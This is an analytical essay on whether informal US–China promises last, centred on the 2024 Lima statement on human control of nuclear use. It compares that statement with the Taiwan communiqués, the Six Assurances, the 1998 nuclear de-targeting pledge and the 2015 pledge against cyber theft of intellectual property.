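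The other side can make cheating less attractive by threatening to retaliate in another area, for example by withdrawing trade concessions. Downs and colleagues point to such linkage between the United States and the Soviet Union when Henry Kissinger ran American foreign policy. In the example, lowering P from 1 to −1 halves the required chance of detection. Washington and Beijing each have many things they could withhold. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But it did so for unrelated reasons, and Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. If the two governments keep these subjects apart, a violation in one would not automatically bring a penalty in the other.

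### Why governments choose informal promises

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman calls it puzzling that governments so often choose soft law, or leave out monitoring and dispute settlement, when both choices make their commitments less credible.

*Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) argues that treaties make a promise more credible by staking the nation's reputation on it. Informal agreements are useful because their status is more ambiguous. A government can conclude them quickly, avoid a fight over ratification, and change or drop them later with less embarrassment. They can still cover serious subjects, as when Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis with an informal, partly secret bargain.

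Most of this fits the Lima statement, which Biden made too late in his term to take a treaty through the Senate. Lipson's argument also explains how the ambiguity that made the statement easy to agree to makes it easy to forget and abandon.

Formality is also a matter of degree. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, define hard law by three features: precise rules, a binding obligation, and an outside body with authority to interpret or apply the rules. Soft law weakens one or more of these. The Lima sentence is soft on all three, since it does not define control, creates no legal duty and leaves each government to judge its own conduct. Abbott and Snidal argue that softer forms can be the better choice when governments are uncertain about an agreement's effects or have very different interests. Both conditions apply to AI in nuclear command. Neither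 side knows what the technology will be able to do in ten years, so a precise rule written in 2024 might have banned the wrong systems.

Unequal power is another possible reason. Koremenos (2014) quotes the legal scholar Jacob Cogan's argument that informal agreements can take account of differences in power that governments cannot acknowledge formally. To agree on a treaty limiting nuclear forces, the US and China would have to settle whether the smaller arsenal should accept a lower limit, an equal one or none. They can endorse human control in a sentence without settling that question. But Koremenos notes that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested the insights of Lipson and others into why governments leave some cooperation informal. Those insights plausibly explain why Biden and Xi chose a sentence, but they do not establish how long such commitments usually last.

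False alarms may better answer Guzman's puzzle. In the example, a 2 per cent yearly chance that an error ends cooperation makes the agreement worth about a tenth less to a patient, honest government. A formal system of accusation and punishment might raise that chance, because officials would find it harder to ignore an alarm they did not believe. Two governments that mostly trust each other's motives could reasonably prefer a vague promise that lets them overlook a doubtful report.

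### What a clean record would prove

If nobody has found either country breaking the Lima commitment by 2034, that would be welcome, but it might only show that the commitment required little of them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this objection to the scholars they call the "managerial" school, led by Abram and Antonia Chayes. These scholars had found that states generally comply with treaties even though punishment is rare. They concluded that most violations result from unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that governments should respond with consultation rather than retaliation.

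Downs and colleagues illustrate the flaw in the inference with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts. The orchestra that has lost three quarters of its rehearsals makes no more mistakes than the other, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But that orchestra may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments similarly choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid ones they expect to break.

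The right test is therefore depth, which Downs and colleagues define as the extent to which an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge 100 per cent tariffs without a deal. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 per cent survives if each side punishes cheating for two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain cuts beyond about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation.

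Early nuclear agreements look shallow by this measure. The 1972 US–Soviet interim agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. The 1979 SALT II treaty would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. START was much deeper, cutting warheads by about 40 per cent without strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues admit that START is an awkward case for their theory, but they doubt how much it proves, because the Soviet political system that had built those weapons was collapsing.

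When the two leaders made the Lima statement, it required almost no change from either government. The United States had promised to keep a human in the loop two years earlier, and there is no sign that China intended to do otherwise. But the commitment could become harder to keep without any change in its wording. If AI becomes reliable enough for generals to trust and missiles leave them less time to decide, keeping a person in charge may mean giving up an advantage. Years of compliance before that point would be weak evidence of what either government would do afterwards.

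The objection has limits. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their method of estimating depth is crude, because nobody can observe what states would have done without an agreement. A shallow promise can also be valuable if both sides fear a rumour more than they want an advantage. And the managerial scholars may be right about gradual automation, which is probably the most likely way for the promise to fail. Threatening punishment would do little to prevent it, since nobody would have decided to cheat. Clearer definitions and regular talks would help more.

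### When leaders change

A new leader may break a promise that a predecessor made. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied this problem in bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They found that non-democracies were more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date when a new leader relied on different groups in society for support than the previous leader had, but that such changes had no effect in democracies.

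*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the test to UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade. Democracies were again at least as consistent as other states, except in trade, where new leaders with different supporters changed policy in both kinds of state. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith 2004) had found that a change of leader disrupted trade far more in autocracies than in democracies. The results may differ because McGillivray and Smith studied changes of leader in general, whereas Leeds and Mattes studied changes in leaders' supporters.

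In a *Book Talk* interview, Mattes (2023) gave two reasons why democracies are steadier. Their leaders need the support of so many people that a new leader's voters usually overlap with the old one's. Legislatures, courts and civil servants can also block or slow a change.

The second reason hardly applies to a sentence in a readout. Congress voted to support NATO when Trump criticised it, but it has no treaty on human control of nuclear weapons to defend, and a president can stop repeating the sentence without anyone's approval. The closest comparison in this research is UN voting, which Mattes describes as an executive decision on matters that most voters do not follow closely. Democracies were also steadier in their UN votes, which is mildly encouraging. But UN votes are public and researchers can count them, while a president who neglects an old promise may leave no record.

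Mattes also warned that political polarisation could weaken the pattern, particularly if each party wants to undo what the other has done. The finding about non-democracies does not yet apply to China, because Xi has led the country throughout.

A change of leader can also repair cooperation. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models states that refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but only while he remains in office. Citizens who value cooperation then have a reason to remove him. This model is more realistic than assuming that cooperation ends for good, since a new president could offer Beijing a fresh start.

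### Would voters punish a broken promise?

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The damage from backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. This helps each leader judge whether the other is bluffing, because a bluffer has reason to back down early.

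Other scholars have applied the idea to international agreements, and it fits easily into the condition above. If a leader pays a one-off price A when his cheating comes to light, restraint pays when

d·q·[(R − P) + (1 − d)·A] ≥ (1 − d)·(T − R).

Setting A to 2 lowers the required chance of detection from 33 to 24 per cent for the impatient government, but only from about 6 to 5 per cent for the patient one. Audience costs therefore matter most for leaders who care little about the future. But A is still multiplied by q, because voters cannot punish a violation they never hear about, so audience costs protect better against a president openly renouncing human control than against one secretly abandoning it.

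Evidence that voters would punish a leader who breaks his word comes mainly from survey experiments. In Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Americans read about a president responding to one foreign country's invasion of another. They disapproved strongly if he threatened to intervene and then did nothing, and 72 per cent gave his inconsistency as the reason.

The Lima commitment is a promise not to do something, so a later experiment is more relevant. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) divided about 2,200 people into six groups. Some read that the president had threatened to use force and then stayed out of a conflict. Others read that he had promised to stay out and then sent troops. He lost support in both cases, but less for breaking the promise to stay out. People judged him less harshly if he said that new information had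 changed his mind. A president who automated part of the launch process could use the same excuse by claiming to have learned that China had already done so.

Voters may also care more about the policy than about the promise. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) tested this with trade agreements. People who already had a view on trade restrictions reacted only weakly to learning that their leader had broken an agreement, while people who had no view reacted strongly. Most people probably have a view on whether a computer should be able to start a nuclear war. They would be angry at a president who allowed it, and nearly as angry if Biden and Xi had never made their commitment in Lima.

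A climate experiment shows more clearly that a voluntary pledge can raise public support for a policy. In late 2018, Tingley and Tomz (*International commitments and domestic opinion*, 2020) asked 2,230 Americans about cutting carbon emissions by 25 per cent, at a cost of $32 a month to each household. Support was 64 per cent when respondents read that the United States had not joined the Paris Agreement, and 78 per cent when they read that it had joined and pledged to make the cut, even though the agreement carries no penalties. The effect held among both Republicans and Democrats.

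Those respondents knew about the pledge because the survey described it and pointed out which policies would break it. Presumably, few American voters could say what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima. Before breaking the pledge could hurt a president politically, a newspaper or a political opponent would have to discover the violation, remind voters of the promise and persuade them that the president had broken it. The vague wording makes persuading them hard, and Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen understanding would leave a president even more room to argue.

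A low standard may also do harm. In further experiments, Tingley and Tomz found that a pledge to do too little made modest policies look acceptable and reduced support for more ambitious ones. The Lima sentence could similarly make a hurried approval look acceptable.

Audience costs can restrain a president only if Beijing also believes that he would suffer them. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) points out that most experiments have tested how citizens judge their own leader, while people in the rival country may not notice the political damage at all. Clear examples of audience costs are rare in crises since 1945, partly because leaders avoid commitments they could not back out of.

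A smaller audience probably matters more for the human-control promise. Tomz found stronger reactions among politically active citizens, and the people most likely to remember the Lima sentence are senators' staff, arms-control officials, journalists who cover the subject and officers in the nuclear forces. They could use it to question a budget request or delay a new system without a public outcry. Their objections would be stronger if the promise also appeared in a military directive or a procurement rule, because officials could lose their jobs for ignoring it.

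## The Taiwan communiqués and the Six Assurances

The oldest non-binding texts between Washington and Beijing are three joint communiqués, from 1972, 1979 and 1982, about Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Officials in both capitals still cite them, and diplomats, senators' staff and journalists compare new American statements about Taiwan with them. In 1982 the United States also gave Taiwan six oral assurances.

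### Acknowledging a position

When President Richard Nixon went to China in February 1972, the United States still recognised the government in Taipei as the government of all China. In the Shanghai communiqué each side set out its own view of Taiwan. The American statement, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces it, "acknowledges that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan strait maintain" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. This wording acknowledged the view without endorsing it. As PBS points out, it also left open who should govern this one China, which mattered because Taipei claimed the mainland and Beijing claimed the island.

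The negotiators weighed individual verbs. In an earlier draft, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13, Documents on China, 1969-1972*, the United States "takes note of" the Chinese position. In the final text, it "does not challenge" that position, which gave Beijing slightly more without endorsing its view.

In the 1979 communiqué establishing diplomatic relations, the United States "recognized" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China and "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The second verb is weaker than the first, but the Chinese text uses *chengren* for both. The Chinese version of the 1972 communiqué had used a weaker expression for "acknowledge", closer to "is aware". American officials told the Senate in 1979 that they went by the English text. Beijing could therefore read the communiqué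 as accepting its claim to Taiwan, while Washington could read it as only noting that claim.

### What the United States said about arms sales in 1982

The United States and China left arms sales to Taiwan unsettled in 1979. They later negotiated for ten months before agreeing on a text about the sales, according to *Negotiation of the 17 August 1982 U.S.—PRC Arms Communiqué* (2009). In that text (Reagan Library, 1982), the United States says that it "does not seek" to keep selling arms to Taiwan as a long-term policy, that its sales "will not exceed" the quality or quantity of recent years, and that it "intends to reduce gradually" those sales, leading in time to "a final resolution".

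Only "will not exceed" sets a limit that an outsider could check. "Does not seek" describes a present aim, "intends" describes a state of mind, and a "final resolution" need not mean an end to sales. Beijing had apparently hoped for more. In China Business Intelligence's *Remembering August 1982 Communique*, a former State Department officer recalls carrying a typed sentence to Beijing that May, under which the United States would "gradually diminish and ultimately cease" its sales, but the word "cease" does not appear in the published text.

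China was just as careful. It stated that in 1979 it had announced "a fundamental policy of striving for peaceful reunification", but it did not promise to refrain from force. The American paragraph on arms then opens with "Having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides", which is the main link in the text between Chinese restraint and reductions in American arms sales. Whether the United States made a promise or a conditional offer depends largely on how much weight a reader gives that phrase.

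### Reagan's memorandum and the Six Assurances

On the day of the communiqué, President Ronald Reagan signed a short directive to his secretaries of state and defence. He wrote that American willingness to reduce arms sales to Taiwan was "conditioned absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, and that Taiwan's defence capability relative to China's "will be maintained". The second instruction is hard to reconcile with the communiqué, which ruled out selling Taiwan more or better weapons. If China's forces improved, Taiwan would need one or the other to keep the balance.

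Beijing had some notice of the condition. Reagan said publicly that day that he fully expected China's approach to remain peaceful, though this was much weaker than stating an absolute condition. According to the Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan and Their Meaning Today*, Reagan put little trust in Chinese promises and secretly placed the memorandum in the National Security Council's files. The council decided to release it in full only in September 2019, the Global Taiwan Institute reports, although parts had been public for years.

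On 14 July 1982, five weeks before the communiqué, the American representative James Lilley reassured Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, by telling him what the United States had not conceded in its talks with Beijing. Lilley's instructions ended with a promise that arms sales would continue, according to the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US mission there.

These statements became the Six Assurances. They exist in three official versions, and the Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan’s Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) compares their wording, particularly the verbs.

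| Subject | Cable to Lilley, 10 July | Version for Taipei to publish, 17 August | Senate testimony, 17 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date for arms sales | "have not agreed" | "has not agreed" | "did not agree" |
| Consulting Beijing on arms sales | "have not agreed" | "has not agreed" | No agreement implied |
| US mediation | "have not agreed" | "will not play" any role | "see no mediation role" |
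| Revising the Taiwan Relations Act | "have not agreed" | "has not agreed" | "no plans" |
| Sovereignty over Taiwan | "have not agreed" to take a position | "has not altered its position" | "no change" |
| Pressing Taiwan to negotiate | "will never do so" | "will not exert pressure" | Will not attempt it |

"We have not agreed" describes only the past. A president could begin consulting Beijing tomorrow without making the statement false, though doing so would defeat its purpose for Taipei. Secretary of State George Shultz further weakened the assurances by telling Lilley that the public version must have "no linkage to President Reagan".

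For almost 38 years the Senate testimony was the only official text in public, and the list came to include an assurance that nobody had given. House resolutions introduced in seven Congresses cited a promise that the United States "would not formally recognize Chinese sovereignty over Taiwan", which appears in none of the three versions. Similarly, the CNAS analysts strengthened the Lima sentence within two years by adding "always" and "final".

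### The hold that Congress has

Many members of Congress thought President Jimmy Carter had betrayed Taiwan by breaking off relations, and in April 1979 Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act. Under the act, the United States "will make available" the defensive arms Taiwan needs, and the president and Congress decide the quantity based solely on their own judgement of those needs. Because the act is a statute, a president cannot override it with a communiqué. To end arms sales by agreement with Beijing, a president would have to persuade Congress to change the law or openly defy the law.

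The act does much less to prevent delay, because no provision sets a deadline for the president to send an arms sale to Congress. *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties* (WTOP News, May 2026) reported that lawmakers had approved a $14 billion package in January, but that the sale could not advance until Trump formally sent it to Congress.

Congress has partly written the Six Assurances into law. Since 2017 it has cited them in 11 acts, nine of them annual defence bills. Much of that language is a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, and none of it settles whether the assurances bind future presidents. A bill now before Congress would go further by requiring congressional review of any step to pause or end arms sales to Taiwan or to negotiate with Beijing about them. Until 2020, administrations describing their policy named the three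 communiqués before the Taiwan Relations Act. Since then they have named the act first and added the assurances. The assurances began as an informal promise and gained standing over four decades, mainly because people in Taipei and Congress kept asking about them.

### Two accounts of the erosion

Beijing complains that the United States sold Taiwan more arms after promising to sell less. In January 1982 Reagan refused to sell Taiwan a fighter more advanced than the F-5E. Ten years later President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16s for about $6 billion, when annual sales had usually been in the hundreds of millions. The Trump administration authorised a record $11 billion package in December 2025, which the $14 billion package would exceed. Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* puts Taiwan's undelivered orders at almost $30 billion.

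The raw figures overstate Beijing's case, because prices have more than tripled since 1982 and Taiwan receives each package over many years. Beijing has a stronger case on quality, because an F-16 was plainly better than anything the United States had sold Taiwan by 1982.

The US government responds that China changed the conditions. John Holdridge, the official who testified in 1982, said that Taiwan's needs must determine the level of arms sales and that a peaceful Chinese policy would reduce those needs. Successive administrations have held that China failed to reduce the threat and at times increased it, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China 201 Taiwan Policy Framework* (2026). China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, passed a law in 2005 that authorises "non-peaceful means" in some circumstances, and fired missiles again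 in 2022. Chinese military flights into the island's air defence identification zone rose from about 380 in 2020 to about 3,000 in 2024, according to counts based on the Taiwanese defence ministry's reports.

But the most damaging sale, the F-16s, came three years before the first of those missile launches. American officials justified it by pointing to China's purchase of Russian Su-27 fighters. That justification is consistent with Reagan's memorandum, but Bush announced the sale at the factory in Texas two months before an election. Chinese conduct explains part of American policy, and American officials used it as an excuse for some of the rest.

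Neither government has to admit a breach, because the United States can say that its reductions in arms sales always depended on peace, and China can say that it still prefers peaceful reunification. Even Our China Story, a popular history site written from the Chinese side, says the Americans made their 1982 statement in consideration of China's peaceful policy.

### Why nobody has renounced the texts

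China has no American text on Taiwan that is more favorable to it than the communiqués. They commit Washington to unofficial relations with Taipei, and the 1982 communiqué contains the only joint wording about selling fewer arms. If Beijing renounced them over a weapons package, it would free an American president from the commitments China values most. The United States can already keep an embassy in Beijing while arming Taiwan. Renouncing the communiqués would gain it little and cause a crisis.

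Both governments therefore argue over small changes of wording. During his visit to Washington in September 2026, Xi publicly pressed the United States for the first time to "oppose" Taiwan's independence, according to The Straits Times' *US policy on Taiwan unchanged after Xi’s visit, says top envoy Perdue*. The American wording is that the United States does not support independence. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said afterwards that American policy had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

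### "1980s is a long way"

The assurance about consulting Beijing faced its hardest test at the May 2026 summit. On 14 May, after the first day of talks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told NBC News that policy on Taiwan was "unchanged as of today". He added that arms sales had not featured prominently that day, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit in Beijing* (2026).

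Trump gave a different impression on the flight home the next day. A reporter reminded him of the 1982 assurance and suggested he had now consulted China. Trump answered, "1980s is a long way," according to the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) of the exchange. He said that Xi had brought up the subject and that he was not going to refuse to discuss it because of "an agreement that was signed in 1982". Trump said they had talked about arms sales "in great detail", and that he had made no commitment either way on Taiwan generally.

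The assurances were oral, and nobody signed them as an agreement with China or anyone else. Rubio made his statement a day before Trump's remarks, so it could not have been a correction of them, as it is sometimes presented. The two accounts may not conflict, since Trump and Xi met again on the Friday.

Analysts told the Associated Press that the conversation might violate the assurances. It probably did not violate their literal wording, because Trump did not agree to any duty to consult Beijing. But he did discuss Taiwan's weapons with Beijing, which Taipei had wanted to prevent. In a Fox News interview broadcast on 16 May, he called the sale "a very good negotiating chip" but also insisted that "Nothing has changed", according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan fared during the Trump Xi summit* (2026). His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, defended the delay by noting that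 earlier presidents had also paused sales, Fortune (2026) reported.

In June a senior diplomat, Michael DeSombre, confirmed to Congress that the president supported the Six Assurances, but could not give a date for the arms sale to Taiwan (Sim, 2026, *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*). In September Beijing reportedly threatened to call off Xi's visit if Washington approved the package (*Arms, chips and communiqués*, 2026). The visit took place, and the package remained pending. Afterwards the American ambassador, David Perdue, said in an interview that the two presidents discussed arms sales to Taiwan every time they met and that policy had not changed.

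It is uncertain how much of the delay is due to Xi. Experts quoted by the Associated Press blamed limited manufacturing capacity for many late deliveries, and the first long-delayed F-16Vs arrived in October. NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* reported that the package includes Patriot missiles and that Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, mentioned the war in the Middle East among the factors Washington had to consider. But manufacturing backlogs do not prevent a president from notifying Congress of a sale. In early December, while visiting the Reagan Library, Trump told reporters only that "we will make a decision", according to UDN's *對台140億美元軍售案 川普：將作出決定*.

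### How far the comparison reaches

"Acknowledge" has lasted because each government can repeat it without giving up its own interpretation. "Human control" has the same advantage, because officials who disagree about whether a ninety-second approval counts as control can all affirm the Lima sentence. But this ambiguity also means that a government could change its practices considerably before the other could show that it had broken its word, and by then both may have changed their practices.

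The events of 2026 also show that a repeated formula is weak evidence of how a government is acting. American officials called their Taiwan policy unchanged in May, June and September, while the presidents began to discuss arms sales regularly and the largest package remained unapproved. If a spokesman says in 2030 that his government still supports human control over nuclear use, that will mostly show that the government has kept the wording.

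The Lima sentence may also mean less than it seems to, because either government could have filed its own interpretation in November 2024, as Reagan did with his memorandum. It could have stated, for example, that authority delegated in advance counts as human control. There is no public evidence that either government did this, but there would be none if the directive were classified.

In other respects, the comparison overstates the Lima sentence's chances of lasting. Negotiators fought over the communiqués line by line, and diplomatic relations between the two countries are based on them, so a government that abandoned them would face serious consequences. Nothing comparable depends on one sentence about nuclear weapons, so it is less likely to survive. More people also monitor the Taiwan promises. Taipei protests when an American official drops a phrase, members of Congress write the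 phrase into law, and the prices of arms sales are published. No third party's survival is tied to the Lima wording, and nobody publishes the settings of a command computer, so compliance is harder to check.

The two subjects are also linked. In 2024, China suspended nuclear talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. At Shenzhen, Xi urged Trump to do the "right thing" on Taiwan in the same meeting where he called for human control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

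The two governments' interests conflict less over AI than over Taiwan, however, which favours the AI commitment. Over Taiwan, each wants something the other refuses to give, so their conduct has strayed from the agreed wording since the beginning. Neither appears to want a machine to start a nuclear war. The Taiwan pattern could therefore be reversed, with officers in both countries keeping the decision in human hands long after their governments stop mentioning Lima. The missing sentence would matter only if one government later saw an advantage in automation and its domestic opponents looked for a promise to hold it to.

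## Earlier security promises between Washington and Beijing

Washington and Beijing disagree most about Taiwan, so their texts about it may be a poor guide to promises on other matters. Since the 1990s the two governments have also made informal promises about aiming missiles, exporting weapons technology, stealing trade secrets, arming reefs and controlling drugs. Most of these promises required more of China than of the United States, which is one reason complaints about broken promises come mainly from Washington.

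### The de-targeting pledge of June 1998

On 27 June 1998, at a Beijing press conference broadcast live on Chinese television, President Jiang Zemin announced that he and President Bill Clinton had decided that their countries "will not target the strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other", according to the official transcript, Public Papers of the Presidents' *The President's News Conference With President Jiang Zemin of China in Beijing* (1998). Neither president signed anything. The White House's long fact sheet, *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998), covers the pledge in one sentence. Like the Lima sentence, it was a short nuclear promise without a treaty, definitions or inspections.

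Washington had wanted the de-targeting pledge before Jiang visited the United States in October 1997. Erlanger (1998) reported in *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles*, for The New York Times, that the talks failed because China also wanted both sides to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The Americans refused, partly because Asian allies relied on US nuclear protection and partly because Washington considered such promises meaningless and unverifiable, though nobody could verify de-targeting either.

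In Beijing, Clinton confirmed that the United States had not changed its position on first use. Jiang then dropped China's condition and restated its own no-first-use policy as a separate point, saying "full stop" aloud after each sentence. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons the month before, and both presidents wanted a successful summit, which probably explains why China accepted in June what it had refused in October.

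The technical change was small. *Mutual Detargeting*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a similar arrangement that the United States and Russia made in 1994. Under that arrangement, three of the four types of American long-range missile held no target data. The fourth, the Minuteman III, had an older guidance computer that always needed a reference point, so crews set it to a patch of open ocean. Crews could restore the real targets in seconds to minutes. In the half-hour attack described earlier, officers needed about five minutes to send the order and launch, and they could retarget the missiles within that time. A government could therefore keep the pledge throughout peacetime with almost no disadvantage if war came.

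Clinton gave three reasons for the agreement: it would show mutual trust, send a helpful signal after the tests in South Asia, and "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch. The last claim was too strong, because de-targeting does not stop a missile from leaving its silo and at best changes where it lands. Bruce Blair and two colleagues warned in 1997 that a Russian missile fired without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its wartime one. De-targeting also offers no protection if leaders believe a false warning, because their crews would load the targets before firing. China already had a much better safeguard against accidents, since it kept its warheads apart from its missiles. Still, The Moscow Times wrote that the Russian version made accidental war somewhat less likely, and even a small reduction in that risk was worth having when it took so little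 effort.

The Moscow Times also noted that Russia had not let outsiders confirm the new settings. There is no public sign that China or the United States ever showed the other its settings. As with command software, a crew could change the setting as soon as an inspector left. Diamond reports in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* that critics called such agreements largely symbolic for this reason.

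### American war plans after the pledge

While Clinton's diplomats sought the pledge, his military planners were adding Chinese targets. In 1982 the Pentagon had removed its major attack options against China from the main US nuclear war plan, because Washington wanted Beijing as a partner against Moscow. FAS's *China in U.S. Nuclear War Planning*, a joint study with the Natural Resources Defense Council, traces how that changed after the Soviet collapse. By early 1994, US Strategic Command had completed a study with 13 pages of scenarios for nuclear war with China. In November 1997, seven months before he met Jiang in Beijing, Clinton ordered planners to widen the targeting of Chinese facilities, and the command then put China back into the main plan, according to the Nautilus Institute.

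The planning continued after the summit. *The Awakening Asian Tiger* (Kristensen, 2000) found that China's missile modernisation had led the United States to target China more. At a Senate hearing in May 2000, military officials cited China as a reason to keep large numbers of nuclear weapons.

None of this broke the pledge if "target" means the coordinates stored in a missile day to day. Planners could keep a list of Chinese targets on file and rehearse striking them while every missile was aimed at the sea. But a Chinese citizen who heard the two presidents on television would have been unlikely to understand the pledge so narrowly. A government could read the Lima sentence just as narrowly.

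Outsiders know even less about what China did. Shortly before the summit, Republicans in Congress expressed shock at a CIA estimate that China had about 13 missiles aimed at the United States. Erlanger reported that their reaction surprised administration officials, because the United States had many times more aimed at China. Beijing has never published evidence that it changed the settings on any of its missiles.

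### Reaffirmations of the de-targeting pledge

In May 2000, at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France declared that "none of our nuclear weapons are targeted at any State", according to the text published by the United Nations (2000). The declaration described their current targeting, but the five states made no promise about the future. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that the declaration was welcome as a confidence-building measure even though crews could retarget some missiles in minutes.

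The two countries most clearly reaffirmed their de-targeting commitment in November 2009, when President Barack Obama and President Hu Jintao cited the commitment of "27 June 1998" in the Obama administration's *Joint Statement* (2009). Jiang and Clinton had announced that promise orally, and it entered a communiqué eleven years later under two other leaders. In January 2022 the leaders of the five nuclear powers reaffirmed their earlier statements on de-targeting, in a text that the American Presidency Project reproduces. Global Times (2022) reported that China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called it the five leaders' first statement on nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen declaration of 2026 did not include de-targeting.

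There is no public sign that either government has withdrawn the pledge, though one report suggests it was interrupted. Global Security Newswire's *China, U.S. Remove Each Other From Nuclear Crosshairs* (2009) relayed a claim by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, that the 2009 text reversed a 2002 Bush administration decision to aim nuclear weapons at China. The claim probably refers to the Nuclear Posture Review leaked in 2002, which named China among the countries against which the United States might need nuclear weapons. That document dealt with planning for possible wars and does not establish that crews loaded Chinese targets into missiles in peacetime.

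The stated pledge therefore lasted more than 23 years, through several changes of leader in both countries. This is the most encouraging precedent that the Lima wording will survive, but it provides almost no evidence about compliance, because nobody outside the missile forces knows whether either side kept the pledge.

The two promises also apply at different times. The 1998 de-targeting pledge is a peacetime promise, and everyone expects crews to load the targets if war looks likely. A government could therefore drop it in the last hour before a war and still claim to have honoured it. A commitment to human control would be worthless if abandoned at that point, because it matters most in a crisis, when leaders have little time and their officers may want a faster system.

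### Hacking for commercial gain

On 25 September 2015, after talks in Washington, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its own companies, as quoted in SC Media's *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*. Both governments published the commitment in their lists of results and set up regular talks between ministers to follow it up. The commitment did not cover spying for national security, which both countries do a great deal. To show a violation, an investigator who caught a Chinese hacker copying a jet engine design would therefore have to prove that the theft was meant to benefit a company and that the government knew about it.

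Nine months later the American security company FireEye published the best-known evidence on compliance. It had studied 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. It found more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Thirteen groups had still broken into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan since the pledge, whereas researchers had tracked 60 to 70 groups in 2013. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a fall of 90 per cent in two years and concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word.

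The pledge probably did not cause most of that decline, because FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* (2016) dates its start to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. There are three other explanations, and *Red Line Drawn* accepts more than one of them.

American pressure is the most obvious explanation for the decline in Chinese hacking. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, exposed a hacking unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage, the first such case against state hackers. FireEye's Laura Galante thought both events contributed, according to CyberCureME's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*. In the weeks before the summit, Washington also threatened sanctions on Chinese companies and officials. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, counted that threat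 among the causes, NDTV reported. It cannot explain a decline that began in 2014, but it may explain why Xi made the promise and why hacking stayed low.

Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption in them. Some military hackers had apparently been stealing for private clients in their spare time. Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) reports FireEye's view that the reforms reduced such rogue operations. Xi would therefore have been promising the Americans to stop something he already wanted to stop for his own reasons.

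The least comforting explanation for the decline is that the hackers became better at hiding. A FireEye analyst told FCW that the Chinese were "recalculating" how to use cyber espionage, not necessarily stopping it. The blog emptywheel pointed out that the report did not break the numbers down, and that companies often discover an intrusion months or years later. This delay seriously weakens the comparison, because FireEye had two years to find the intrusions of April 2014 but only a few weeks to find those of May 2016. Some of the fall at the end of the series must come from that difference.

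Some of the decline in Chinese hacking was probably real. FireEye earned money by responding to break-ins and had no commercial reason to play them down. That summer it cut staff and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, according to International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. The company blamed smaller and shorter clean-up projects, which would fit a fall in large Chinese intrusions but also a shift to other kinds of attack.

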